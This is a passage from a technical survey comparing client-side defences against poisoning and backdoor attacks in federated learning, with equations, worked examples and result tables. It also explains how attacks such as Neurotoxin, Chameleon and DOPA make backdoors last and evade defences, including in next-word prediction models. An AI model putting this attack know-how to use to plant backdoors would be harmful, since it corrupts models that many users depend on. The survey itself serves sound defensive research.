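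Bursts are rare when the server selects clients at random. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and it draws ten per round, five or more malicious clients appear together about once in 1,500 rounds. Frequent bursts therefore require some coordination among the malicious clients. The 2021 tests of FL-WBC used an extreme version of this burst pattern.

LeadFL runs alongside a defence on the server. According to Zhu and colleagues, it frequently cut the attack success rate of backdoors from over 75% with state-of-the-art defences to under 10%, and it withstood bursty attacks on both IID and non-IID data. It also always reduced main-task accuracy by less than other client-side defences did. In the published code, *Client Self-Defense against Model Poisoning in Federated Learning*, the default experiment uses a backdoor with a nine-pixel trigger on Fashion-MNIST. The server in that experiment uses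 Bulyan, which repeatedly applies Krum to select a set of updates and then takes their trimmed mean.

These results fill a gap left by Sun and colleagues, who did not test backdoors with triggers. But "frequently" means that LeadFL may have failed to stop some attacks, and its loss of accuracy may still be large even if it is smaller than that of other client-side defences. A lower success rate also doesn't show how LeadFL works. Honest clients use the penalty both during and after the attack, so it may work partly by keeping the backdoor from taking hold, not only by stopping it from lasting. Tracking the size of $\delta$ in the rounds after an attack would separate the two effects.

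Dao and colleagues cite LeadFL but report no results for it in their benchmark, so the main evidence still comes from its designers.

### What a certified radius would require

Zhu and colleagues also analyse convergence and state their robustness guarantee as a certified radius. Such radii are comparable only if they measure the same kind of tampering. CRFL's radius limits the size of the trigger, while FLCert's guarantee depends on the number of malicious clients.

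The propagation formula shows what a guarantee of recovery would need. Suppose the matrix $\mathbf{I} - \eta H$ never stretches any vector by more than a factor $\rho$, for any honest client or batch. If the clients have equal weight, then after one round of $I$ steps

$$\|\hat\delta_t\| \le \rho^{I}\,\|\hat\delta_{t-1}\|.$$

With $\rho = 0.99$ and 19 steps, at most 83% of the damage remains after one round and at most 38% after five. FL-WBC's Theorem 2 does not provide an upper limit on the remaining damage.

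However, a single flat direction makes $\rho$ at least 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Neural networks have many flat directions, so this kind of proof would have to assume that the penalty had removed them. Like FL-WBC's guarantee, it would depend on an assumption about the Hessian.

### FedDefender trains against false labels

Park and colleagues designed FedDefender to counter untargeted poisoning. One part of the defence prepares the client's model for harmful updates, and the other limits what the client learns from a shared model that may already be poisoned.

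For each batch, the client makes a second copy with some false labels. It gives each image the label of another image, chosen at random from the ten that look most similar to the network. Similar images usually belong to the same class, so only 5 to 20% of the labels end up wrong. The client then takes a trial gradient step on this corrupted batch:

$$\tilde W = W - \eta\,\nabla F_{\text{false}}(W).$$

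Next it calculates the gradient for the correct labels at $\tilde W$, but applies it to the original parameters:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla F_{\text{true}}(\tilde W).$$

The client looks for parameters that would still give correct answers after a step of bad training. Park and colleagues compare this to vaccination. When they moved a trained model's parameters in random directions, accuracy fell less than it did for a model trained without this method, which indicates a flatter loss.

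The second part uses knowledge distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's predictions. In ordinary distillation, a client would copy the shared model's mistakes along with its knowledge. FedDefender attaches a small extra classifier halfway up the client's network and trains only that classifier and the layers below it on the shared model's predictions. Deeper layers memorise false information more easily, so they learn from the client's own labels and the extra classifier instead.

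The client also checks the shared model against its own labels. It trains the extra classifier on a mixture,

$$\hat y = (1 - \alpha)\,y + \alpha\,p,$$

where $y$ is the true label written as a vector, $p$ is the shared model's prediction, and $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity between $y$ and the prediction. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. If the shared model predicts $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, $\alpha$ is 0.95 and the client mostly follows the model. If it predicts $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$, $\alpha$ is 0.12 and the mixture is about $(0.89, 0.10, 0.01)$, so the true label dominates. For simplicity, this example leaves out a step that sharpens the predictions.

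This check would do little against a backdoor. A backdoored model predicts correctly on a client's ordinary images, so $\alpha$ stays high and the client trusts the model. The client would need images with the trigger to notice the problem, which is why *FLIP* has clients reconstruct likely triggers first.

### How much accuracy FedDefender recovered

Park and colleagues used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and the server selected ten at random in each of 100 rounds. The malicious clients trained on randomly changed labels. The clients' data were non-IID and came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the last five rounds. Multi-Krum applies Krum repeatedly to select several updates.

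| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 68.8 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 18.9 |
| Plain average and FL-WBC | 68.3 | 43.8 | 31.6 | 18.8 |
| Plain average and FedDefender | 78.2 | 51.8 | 35.6 | 22.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 73.1 | 47.8 | 37.3 | 20.6 |
| Multi-Krum and FedDefender | 81.9 | 53.2 | 39.0 | 22.4 |

Park and colleagues report accuracy gains of 17 to 20% in their summary, which appear to be relative gains. On CIFAR-100 with plain averaging, for example, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 51.8%, a relative gain of 20% but only 8.8 percentage points. Across the six server rules they tested against this attack, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 10.9 points. On FEMNIST, even the defended model misclassified more than three quarters of the characters, so the gain there matters little in practice.

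FL-WBC hardly changed accuracy in either direction. Sun and colleagues designed it for targeted attacks, so this result is not evidence that it fails at its intended task. It shows that a defence against targeted attacks may not help against a general loss of accuracy.

Some of FedDefender's gain probably has nothing to do with the attack. With Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, raising the share of malicious clients from 10% to 25% lowered accuracy without FedDefender only from 74.1% to 72.5%, while FedDefender added between 5.5 and 8.8 points across that range. The attack seems to do too little damage to explain a gain that large. FedDefender may also train better models on non-IID data regardless of any attack. Its equations describe two updates of the client's model per batch where ordinary training makes one, which could matter in a run of only 100 rounds. A comparison without malicious clients,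 and with the same number of updates, would show how much of the gain comes from resisting poison.

Park and colleagues also tested this more directly. After each round, they calculated a clean model by leaving out that round's malicious updates, then compared the predictions of the clients' models with those of the clean and poisoned models. With FedDefender, the similarity was 0.64 to the clean model and 0.53 to the poisoned one. With ordinary distillation, it was 0.55 and 0.61. Clients using FedDefender therefore took more from the honest part of the shared model. But the comparison removes only one round's poison, so it doesn't show how quickly older damage fades.

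FedDefender also helped against attackers who could see honest clients' updates, but it made little difference when the server's own defence failed completely. In LIE, one such attack, the attacker hides noise within the normal spread of honest updates. When the server discarded updates above a certain length, LIE reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 12.3%, and FedDefender raised it only to 14.0%.

### MSDFL makes outputs less sensitive

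MSDFL stands for "Model Stability Defense for Federated Learning". Guo and colleagues treat an attack as a small shift $\varepsilon$ of the parameters that has got past the server, and look for parameters that work well even after the worst such shift:

$$\min_W \max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le r} F(W + \varepsilon).$$

Let $f_y(W)$ be the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. For a small shift of length at most $r$,

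$$f_y(W + \varepsilon) \approx f_y(W) + \nabla f_y(W) \cdot \varepsilon \ge f_y(W) - r\,\|\nabla f_y(W)\|.$$

The worst case therefore depends on the length of the gradient of $f_y$. For a probability of 0.9 and a shift of length 0.1, the probability could fall to 0.7 if the gradient has length 2, but only to 0.85 if it has length 0.5. MSDFL penalises this length by adding $\lambda\|\nabla f_y(W)\|$, averaged over the batch, to each honest client's loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

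The penalty slows learning for the correct label but not for the others. To avoid this imbalance, Guo and colleagues developed HMSDFL, which penalises the sensitivity of all the logits, the scores that the network turns into probabilities. Its penalty is $\lambda\|J\|_F^2$, where $J$ is the Jacobian matrix of the logits with respect to the parameters, with one row per class. Calculating $\|J\|_F^2$ exactly takes one backward pass through the network per class, so HMSDFL estimates it from random combinations of the logits. A single combination is usually enough.

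In the main tests, up to 20% of 50 clients were malicious and could see the honest clients' updates. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy HMSDFL added on IID CIFAR-10. The second attack, named after Fang, pushes the shared model in the opposite direction to honest training. In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small clean dataset and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction to its own update.

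| Server's rule | Gain against LIE | Gain against Fang |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.41 | 3.33 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.83 | 3.16 |
| Median | 7.91 | 1.20 |
| Bulyan | 7.24 | 0.66 |
| FLTrust | 2.09 | 0.43 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the smaller gains against the Fang attack to its consistent push in one direction, whereas LIE adds irregular noise. They also tested HMSDFL on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, where it raised accuracy under LIE from 75.4% to 79.3% with the trimmed mean.

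HMSDFL also raised accuracy in most of the tests without an attack. The HMSDFL paper explains that differences between clients' data disturb the shared model much as an attack does, so a stable model is less affected by both. The gains in the table therefore do not measure resistance to poisoning alone.

Guo and colleagues also report that their methods reduced the model's instability under attack by up to 99.93%, but this is weaker evidence because they measure instability by the quantity that the penalty is designed to shrink. If training halved every logit and its sensitivity, the measure would improve, but the same shift in the parameters could still change the predicted label. Whether the label changes depends on the model's sensitivity relative to the correct label's lead over the other labels.

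In several settings, neither MSDFL nor HMSDFL improved accuracy, because the attack had already destroyed the model's ability to learn. In one non-IID test against LIE, accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing, and the best value of $\lambda$ raised it only to about 20%. Users also have to find that value by trial and error. If $\lambda$ is too small, it gives no protection, and if it is too large, the model can't learn its main task.

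### Less harm now or faster recovery later

LeadFL needs more curvature to remove damage, but HMSDFL tends to reduce curvature. For the usual classification loss, the main part of the Hessian for a single image is

$$H \approx J^{\top} A\, J,$$

where the matrix $A$ depends on the predicted probabilities. If those stay the same and $J$ is halved, this part of the Hessian falls to a quarter. Each step of honest training then removes less of $\delta$.

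For example, a model might have one parameter $w$, output $aw$ and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(aw - y)^2$. Its sensitivity is $a$ and its curvature is $a^2$. An attack shifts $w$ by 1, and honest clients then train at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Sensitivity $a$ | Curvature $a^2$ | Output error at first | Output error after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.15 |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

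The less sensitive model starts with half the error, but it has lost that lead after four steps and is clearly worse after ten. Low sensitivity therefore helps more against an attack that continues in every round, because the model never has time to recover, while higher curvature helps more after a single attack. In directions that are already almost flat, training corrects little in either case, so lower sensitivity doesn't have the drawback of slower recovery there.

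This trade-off suits the threats the designers had in mind. Guo and colleagues tested untargeted attacks, which usually last throughout training, while LeadFL addresses backdoors planted in bursts. The calculation also suggests that the two penalties would be hard to combine, because they would push the curvature in opposite directions. MSDFL offers no obvious protection against backdoors, since clients reduce the model's sensitivity only on their own images, and the model's output on an image with a trigger may depend on quite different parameters.

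### Tuning ordinary training

A simpler option is to choose better settings for ordinary training. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) examines the honest clients' learning rate, batch size and number of local epochs (passes through their own data). Without any other defence, tuning these settings shortened the 50%-lifespan of the backdoor attack A3FL by 98.6% and lowered main-task accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

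The propagation formula helps explain why such settings matter. In a direction with curvature 0.2, a round of 19 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 leaves 96% of the damage. Raising the rate to 0.1 leaves 68%, and also making five passes through the data instead of one leaves 15%. In a perfectly flat direction, changing these settings does not reduce the damage.

This result means that a new training rule should beat well-tuned ordinary training at the same loss of accuracy, not just training with default settings. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* criticises the field for choosing honest clients' settings ad hoc, which makes attacks look stronger.

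Another recent defence, *SPMC* (2025), uses clients' contributions to one another's training rather than curvature. It estimates these contributions and reduces the influence of clients that deviate from the rest.

The table compares the methods that change how honest clients train. The overhead listed is what each method adds to a client's ordinary training. FedDefender's overhead follows from its equations. The figures for MSDFL and HMSDFL are Guo and colleagues' own estimates, which may be too low because reducing the length of a gradient requires differentiating through the gradient itself.

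| Method | Change to honest training | Attack addressed | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FL-WBC (2021) | Adds noise where gradients change little | Targeted poisoning | No extra gradients; random numbers and two stored copies of the parameters |
| LeadFL (2023) | Adds a Hessian term to the loss | Backdoors and other targeted poisoning, especially in bursts | Curvature estimates; the cost depends on the approximation |
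| FedDefender (2023) | Trains against false labels and distils the shared model into the lower layers | Untargeted poisoning | About three gradient calculations per batch instead of one, plus predictions from the shared model and a search for similar images |
| MSDFL (2025) | Penalises the sensitivity of the correct label's probability | Untargeted poisoning | One extra backward pass per batch and memory for one more set of parameters |
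| HMSDFL (2025) | Penalises the sensitivity of all logits | Untargeted poisoning | One extra backward pass per random combination, usually one per batch |
| Tuned settings (2025) | Changes the learning rate, batch size and number of local epochs | Backdoors | Trial runs to find the settings; more local epochs cost proportionally more |

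## Can poisoned parameters be repaired instead of disturbed?

A repair depends on what the attacker changed, unlike FL-WBC's noise and LeadFL's penalty. The defender needs either a substitute for the unknown clean parameters, such as a client's own earlier model or the server's record of past updates, or knowledge of the behaviour the attacker planted. The planted behaviour is sometimes easier to find, because a backdoor leaves traces in the poisoned model.

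### Finding the trigger and training it away

An honest client that knew the trigger could add it to its own images, keep the correct labels and train on the result. Damage that didn't affect the loss on the client's ordinary images would then raise the loss on the triggered ones, and gradient descent would start to correct the damage.

In *FLIP*, the client searches the shared model for possible triggers. A candidate consists of a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the trigger covers each pixel, and a pattern $z$, which sets the colours. Adding it to an image $x$ gives

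$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot z.$$

The client keeps the model fixed and adjusts $m$ and $z$ to minimise the loss for a chosen wrong label plus a penalty on the size of the mask. This produces a small patch that makes the model give that label.

1. When the server first selects it, the client searches for one general trigger per label and estimates how hard it is to turn each class into each other class. With ten classes this takes ten searches, whereas treating every ordered pair separately would take 90.
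2. It picks pairs of classes that are far apart and searches for a trigger for each pair. It searches in both directions if it has more than five images of each class, and otherwise in one.
3. It adds these triggers to its images, keeps the correct labels, and trains on them together with its clean images.

After training, whoever uses the model also discards any prediction whose highest probability is below a threshold, which is 0.3 for the two simpler datasets and 0.4 for CIFAR-10.

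Step 2 hardens the model against small patches in general, rather than searching specifically for the attacker's trigger. A backdoor makes one label unusually easy to reach, but FLIP prioritises pairs of labels that are hard to confuse, because its designers expect the extra training to help more there.

The experiments used 100 clients with non-IID data. Four of the ten clients in each round were malicious, and they attacked in every round after the model converged. The table gives the attack success rate as a percentage, with main-task accuracy in brackets.

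| Version | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100.0 (98.7) | 100.0 (80.4) | 84.7 (77.8) |
| Threshold only | 51.8 (96.9) | 98.5 (79.7) | 83.1 (72.9) |
| Training against triggers only | 22.4 (97.2) | 30.7 (78.8) | 52.5 (75.3) |
| Both | 1.9 (96.6) | 17.7 (73.0) | 22.9 (71.3) |

Only the third row shows how far FLIP repaired the parameters. On CIFAR-10, the repaired model still gave the attacker's label to more than half of the images with the trigger. The threshold caught many of these images because the training had made the model less confident about them. However, the threshold leaves the backdoor in place and protects only users who apply it.

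FLIP's results did not depend on a particular search method. With ABS instead of the original search, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 22.4%, and accuracy was 3.6 percentage points higher, at 74.9%.

*FLIP* claims that all nine rival defences fail against this continuous attack, but its own results for Krum contradict this. Krum kept the attack success rate to 0.1% on MNIST and 18.8% on CIFAR-10, both lower than FLIP's rates, although Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 40.3%. When each malicious client attacked in just one round, FLIP reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 80.5% to 7.8%. The trimmed mean reduced it to 5.8% and had an accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 73.4% for FLIP. FLIP is therefore most useful when attacks continue, but honest clients then have to keep correcting new damage.

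### Patching the finished model

*Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Molina-Coronado, 2024) proposes correcting the model after training has ended. In every round, for each class in its own data, each honest client finds the wrong label that a small trigger can most easily make the model predict. It refines these triggers from round to round. After the last round, it adds them to its images, keeps the correct labels, and fine-tunes the finished model on these images and its clean ones.

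This avoids having to train against triggers in every round. It also keeps the triggers on honest clients' devices, so attackers cannot use them to plan attacks that evade the patch. However, the shared model can remain poisoned until training ends.

The formula for choosing the label includes the model's loss on clean images, but this term cannot affect the choice because it is the same for every trigger and every wrong label.

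Molina-Coronado tested the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a small network of about 165,000 parameters. Training lasted 50 rounds, and 40% of the clients were malicious. The table gives attack success rates (%) on non-IID MNIST. LFighter, a server defence, sorts the updates into two groups and treats the denser one as malicious.

| Attack | No defence | LFighter | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
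| Scaled-up malicious updates | 99.1 | 99.1 | 6.4 |
| Trigger divided among malicious clients | 99.2 | 99.0 | 4.2 |
| Neurotoxin | 83.6 | 0 | 0 |

Under attack, accuracy was 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points lower with patching than without a defence. With patching, no attack on non-IID Fashion-MNIST succeeded more than 0.4% of the time. The advantage of patching is limited to non-IID data, however. On IID data, LFighter reduced the success rates of all three attacks to zero on both datasets, while patching left rates of up to 3.9%.

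These results need independent confirmation. The paper is a preprint and does not compare its method with FLIP, the most similar earlier one. Unlike *FLIP*, it also has no test against an attacker who knows the defence. Its conclusion gives attack success rates "below 3%", but three of its results are higher. On IID Fashion-MNIST, all seven figures for RoseAgg, a rival defence, are identical to those for no defence, which may be a copying error.

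*FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method that involves the server in the search. Each client looks for the smallest mask that activates a backdoor, and the server averages the masks and keeps the pixels whose average is at least 0.5. The clients then create patterns for this shared mask that disturb the model's output as much as possible, and train the model to rely less on that part of the image. Pooling the masks should help clients whose own data cover only a few classes. Yan and colleagues report that the method lowered attack success by at most 6.3% for two types of attack and by over 97% for a third. The first two reductions are presumably small because the method was compared with defences that already stopped most attacks of those types.

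Cleaning the clients' data aims to prevent poisoning rather than repair a poisoned model. *FL-PBM* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) has clients remove highly suspicious images before training and blur moderately suspicious ones. This filtering runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the device's owner cannot alter. It can stop an attacker who corrupts a client's data, but not one who can send the server any parameters they like.

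### Purifying the shared model with a client's own history

Trigger searches assume that there is a trigger. *SPFL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2023) instead has each client use its own earlier model as a reference. At the start, every client trains the initial model on its own data and keeps a copy, called the teacher. The shared model that it then receives from the server is called the student. The server's parameters never replace the teacher's.

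For each batch, the client first updates the student to minimise

$$L_S = L_{\text{label}} + \beta_1 L_{\text{prediction}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{attention}}.$$

The first term is the usual loss on the client's labels. The second measures how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. The third compares their attention maps, which show the parts of an image that contribute most to the correct label. The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ grow steadily during training, because the teacher has learned little early on. The client then updates the teacher with the labels and the student's predictions, so the teacher also learns from other clients' data. The client sends only the student to the server. After training, the client classifies an image by averaging the two models' scores.

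The tests used ten clients, all of which trained in every round. SPFL kept the attack success rate at around 10% for every attack, even when nine clients were malicious in every round. The measure includes test images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, about a tenth of the total, so a clean model would also score about 10%. SPFL's accuracy under attack was up to 4 percentage points higher than plain averaging's on MNIST and 1 to 3 points higher on CIFAR-10.

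The attention term was essential to this result. Without it, the attack success rate eventually reached 100% on MNIST and 97% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. As with FedDefender's check, predictions on ordinary images do not reveal a backdoor. A simpler attention map that weighted all channels equally also failed, with an attack success rate above 90%. Liu and colleagues attribute their version's success to the extra weight it gives to features that support the correct label. It is still unclear why matching attention on images without a trigger should remove the model's response to the trigger.

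The results also describe the clients' own pairs of models, not the shared model. If nine of ten clients are malicious, the shared model may well remain poisoned, and the honest client's teacher would protect only that client. That client could also avoid the attack by training alone. Liu and colleagues do not report how accurate a model trained alone would be, so the experiment does not show how much the client still gains from federated learning in this case.

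The teacher is trustworthy only if it predates the attack. A phone that joins later has to build its first teacher from a shared model that may already contain the backdoor. Someone who receives only the finished model has no teacher. Clients must also store and train a second model, which roughly doubles their computation, and the attention maps add more.

The same experiments are one of the few tests of FL-WBC by another team. FL-WBC shortened the life of backdoors planted in a single round, but the attack success rate rose again when the attackers returned. Without any attack, FL-WBC lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on MNIST and by up to 10 on CIFAR-10, twice the upper limit of 5% that Sun and colleagues gave for several of their settings in 2021. Liu and colleagues used a much larger network, with 11 million parameters, and had reason to favour their own method.

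### Flipping updates after training

A server can also try to reverse parts of the training. *FLAIN* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025; first published as a preprint in 2024) is based on the observation that some neurons respond to a trigger but remain almost inactive on clean images. The method works on one fully connected layer near the end of the network.

The server needs the layer's initial weights and a small clean dataset with a balanced mix of classes. After the last round, it runs the clean images through the model and records how active each input to the layer is on average. For the least active inputs, it reverses the total change that training made to their weights:

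$$w^{*} = w_0 - (w - w_0).$$

Here $w_0$ is the initial weight and $w$ is the trained weight. The server then includes inputs that are slightly more active and repeats the process until accuracy on the clean images falls by more than a set limit.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.5. Its update is 0.4, so flipping the update's sign gives a weight of 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. If the trigger produces an activation of 2, the unflipped weight adds 1.0 to the score of the attacker's label. Pruning sets the weight to zero and removes that contribution, while flipping changes the contribution to −0.6, which lowers the label's score.

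Flipping does not restore the clean model. If honest clients' images never activate the input, the gradient for its weight is zero, so clean training would have left the weight at 0.1. Flipping moves the weight to the other side of 0.1, just as far away as before. This does little harm to ordinary predictions as long as the input stays inactive, but removing a backdoor that shares neurons with the main task would do more harm.

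An honest client would struggle to do this alone, even with clean data and a saved copy of the initial weights. If its data contained only shoes and bags, it could damage neurons that other clients need to recognise shirts, and its accuracy check would not detect the damage. FL-WBC's mask has the same problem. Even a correct change would apply only to the client's own copy of the model, and averaging would dilute it in the next round.

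### Tracing and removing malicious updates

*Never Too Late* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find the malicious updates and subtract them. The server has to store every shared model and every client's update. It also needs one poisoned input that someone has caught, such as a road sign that the finished model misread because of a sticker.

The server gives this input to each stored model and compares the output with that of the finished model. In a round when attackers strengthen the backdoor, the outputs suddenly become more similar. The server uses three anomaly detectors to find these jumps and combines their votes to decide which rounds were attacked. It then flags clients that took part in more than two of these rounds, subtracts their updates from those rounds, and rescales the result.

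In the experiments, ten of 100 clients trained in each round. The table gives percentages before and after the repair.

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, whole trigger | 97.6 → 5.6 | 98.5 → 96.9 |
| MNIST, divided trigger | 98.4 → 18.0 | 98.9 → 95.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, whole trigger | 99.5 → 8.0 | 87.5 → 82.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, divided trigger | 99.8 → 18.9 | 85.3 → 79.9 |

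The repair worked better than the identification of attackers. Depending on the setting, 21 to 54% of the clients the method flagged were honest, and it found only 41 to 83% of the malicious ones. A server could use the flags to decide which updates to remove, but they would be too unreliable to justify banning clients.

Subtraction also leaves a subtler error, because later honest updates were responses to the poisoned model and would have been different without the attack. The model in the earlier example has curvature 2 in one direction and 0 in the other. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten steps of honest training reduce an attack's initial difference of $\delta = (1, 1)$ to about $(0.107, 1)$. Subtracting the original malicious update then changes $\delta$ by $(-1, -1)$, to about $(-0.893, 0)$. The repair is exact in the flat direction but overshoots in the curved one, because honest training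 had already removed most of the damage there.

That error is fairly easy to fix, since another ten steps of honest training would shrink it to about −0.10. Subtraction complements honest training well because it removes damage that honest training cannot. Zeng and colleagues prove a limit on how far the repaired model can be from a "healthy" one, but they build the healthy model from the same honest updates, so their theorem does not cover this error.

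An ordinary client cannot trace an attack in this way because it sees only the shared model, and only in rounds when the server selects that client. For the server, the main obstacle is storage. With 11 million four-byte parameters, storing ten updates per round over 1,000 rounds would take about 440 gigabytes. The method is also incompatible with secure aggregation, a common privacy measure that lets the server see only the combined update. Retraining from a model saved before the attack needs far less storage, but the server must know when the attack began, and it loses all the honest clients' updates since then.

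### A trigger and a memorised photograph

Suppose an attacker has poisoned a model so that it gives the label "bird" to any image with a white square in the corner and to one particular photograph of a ship.

The white square is a good target for FLIP, whose search is designed to find a small pattern that makes the model classify many different images as birds. A client with 600 images can then produce up to 600 corrected examples. Each one directly counteracts the backdoor, whereas FL-WBC's noise is not aimed at it.

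The ship has no trigger pattern to find. Adding part of the photograph to other images would probably not make the model call them birds, so a search would return unrelated patches. Training on those patches might make the model more robust in general, but it would not specifically correct the false label. FL-WBC does not depend on a trigger, and Sun and colleagues tested it on such memorised images. *FLIP* reports results only for fixed patches and leaves triggers such as reflections to future work. It does not include FL-WBC among the nine defences it compares, so neither paper shows which method would work better on either problem.

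Tracing might work for the photograph because it needs only one misclassified input, not a trigger, although Zeng and colleagues tested it only on backdoors. But once someone notices the error and knows that the photograph shows a ship, an honest client can also add it to its training data with the correct label.

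## Do the defences hold against durable and repeated attacks?

An attack can be prolonged in two ways. An attacker may attack once and leave a lasting effect, which is the problem FL-WBC addresses, or may attack round after round, renewing the effect before honest training removes it. Sun and colleagues derived their formula for rounds without attacks, so it doesn't cover renewed attacks. Their experiments barely test these either, because attacks occurred only about once in ten rounds. The bursty attacks that LeadFL addresses fall somewhere between the two cases.

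### When the attacker keeps coming back

Suppose that honest clients using a defence remove a fraction $r$ of the attack effect in each round, and that the attacker then adds an amount $a$. If $E_n$ is the size of the effect just after the $n$th attack,

$$E_n = (1-r)\,E_{n-1} + a.$$

The effect stops growing when each round removes as much as the attacker adds, so that $rE = a$. It settles at $a/r$ just after each attack and at $a/r - a$ just before the next.

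| Effect just after an attack | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1st attack | $a$ | $a$ |
| 2nd attack | $1.5a$ | $1.9a$ |
| 5th attack | $1.94a$ | $4.10a$ |
| 10th attack | $2.00a$ | $6.51a$ |
| Final level | $2a$ | $10a$ |
| Final level if attacks come every tenth round | $1.001a$ | $1.54a$ |

The last row shows why tests with occasional attacks are a poor guide to how a defence handles constant ones. With nine attack-free rounds between attacks, the effect peaks about one and a half times as high under the slow defence as under the fast one, but this rises to five times when attacks come every round.

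An attacker can also succeed by repeating attacks that are each harmless alone. If the model starts to give the false answers once the effect exceeds $3a$, a test with a single attack would show no difference between a defence with $r = 0.5$ and one with $r = 0.1$, but under repeated attacks the first holds indefinitely and the second fails at the fourth attack.

The recurrence assumes that every attack pushes in the same direction with equal strength. In practice, malicious clients' gradients shrink as the model learns the planted answers, so the effect may settle below $a/r$. The fraction $r$ also varies between directions. In a perfectly flat direction, $r$ is zero, so the effect grows by $a$ every round.

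The limited evidence on FL-WBC is consistent with this pattern. In the SPFL experiments, FL-WBC helped against a single attack but not after the attackers returned.

### Attacks designed to last

An attacker can also lower $r$ by placing the damage where honest training corrects little. Neurotoxin, a 2022 attack by Zhang and colleagues, does this by avoiding the few parameters that make up most of an honest update's length. In next-word prediction, some of the backdoor survived for over 170 rounds. Neurotoxin could even make a single word work as a trigger, although honest updates almost always overwrite single-word backdoors.

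Neurotoxin's backdoor lasts, but the attacker has to repeat the attack many times to plant it. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker take part in at least 40 rounds, with one malicious client among the ten in each. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave a single malicious client only about five chances, and Neurotoxin's success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed below 2% whatever the server did. With ten malicious clients out of 100, the success rate reached 63.5% under plain averaging, but only 3.4% when the server limited the length of each update.

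At least one client-side defence, Molina-Coronado's patching method, stopped the attack on non-IID MNIST, but the method gives no protection during training.

*Chameleon* (2023), by Dai and Li, makes backdoors more durable by training the network to represent images with the trigger much like ordinary images of the attacker's chosen class, and unlike images of their true class. The backdoor then presumably depends on features that honest clients reinforce when they train on their own data. If so, it would be harder for FL-WBC to remove, because FL-WBC adds less noise to parameters whose gradients respond strongly to the client's data.

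The full-combination attack (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the older idea of dividing a trigger among malicious clients. Each malicious client trains on a different combination of the pieces, so the model learns to respond to many incomplete versions of the trigger. *SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of malicious clients needed grows quickly. A trigger in four pieces needs 14, and one in nine pieces needs 510, which is more than the total number of clients in most experiments. In Feng and colleagues' tests on Fashion-MNIST, the four-piece version's success rate fell from about 98% to 31% within 50 rounds. The simpler divided trigger fell to about 20%, so the extra combinations slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Feng and colleagues give no results for any defence.

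DOPA needs far fewer resources. Its attacker controls one client out of 100 and attacks only during a window of 50 rounds, in which the server selects that client about five times. The attacker simulates several ways honest training might proceed and looks for one trigger that works on all of them. On mildly non-IID CIFAR-10 data, the attack's success rate was 100% under plain averaging and the trimmed mean, and 99.9% under the median. It remained close to 100% for 2,000 rounds under some server defences, and the attack stayed effective for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean. All 12 defences in the main comparison act on the server, so these results don't show how well a client-side defence would work.

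It is also unclear how much of DOPA's effect a client-side defence could remove. Qin and colleagues noticed that the trigger still worked in some runs where Krum had rejected every malicious update. They then tried it on a model trained without any malicious clients, and it worked 50.4% of the time. The attack effect $\delta$ is zero for such a model, so even a perfect defence against lasting damage would leave a trigger that works about half the time, because the trigger exploits a weakness that ordinary training produces. This seems to depend on the task, since DOPA succeeded less than 1% of the time against Krum on the larger TinyImageNet dataset.

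### Neurotoxin's parameters and FL-WBC's noise

The Neurotoxin attack changes parameters that honest clients rarely move much, and FL-WBC adds noise to parameters whose gradients hardly change. The two sets overlap most clearly in parameters that the honest clients' data do not use at all. These parameters have zero gradients for every batch, so FL-WBC adds noise to them, and honest training does not overwrite a backdoor placed there.

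The overlap is large partly because both sets are large. Neurotoxin worked best when it avoided only a small percentage of the parameters, which left nearly the whole network available. At a noise level of 0.4, FL-WBC's mask may also let noise through to most of the network. Two sets that each cover most of a network will share many parameters however they were chosen.

The criteria differ for some parameters. If a parameter's gradient is large but steady, honest clients move the parameter a long way, so Neurotoxin avoids it, while FL-WBC adds noise to it. If the gradient jumps between 0.5 and −0.5 from batch to batch, the movements largely cancel over a round, and Neurotoxin may use the parameter. Because the gradient changes by 1 at each jump, FL-WBC with a noise level of 0.4 adds noise to the parameter in only about 3% of steps.

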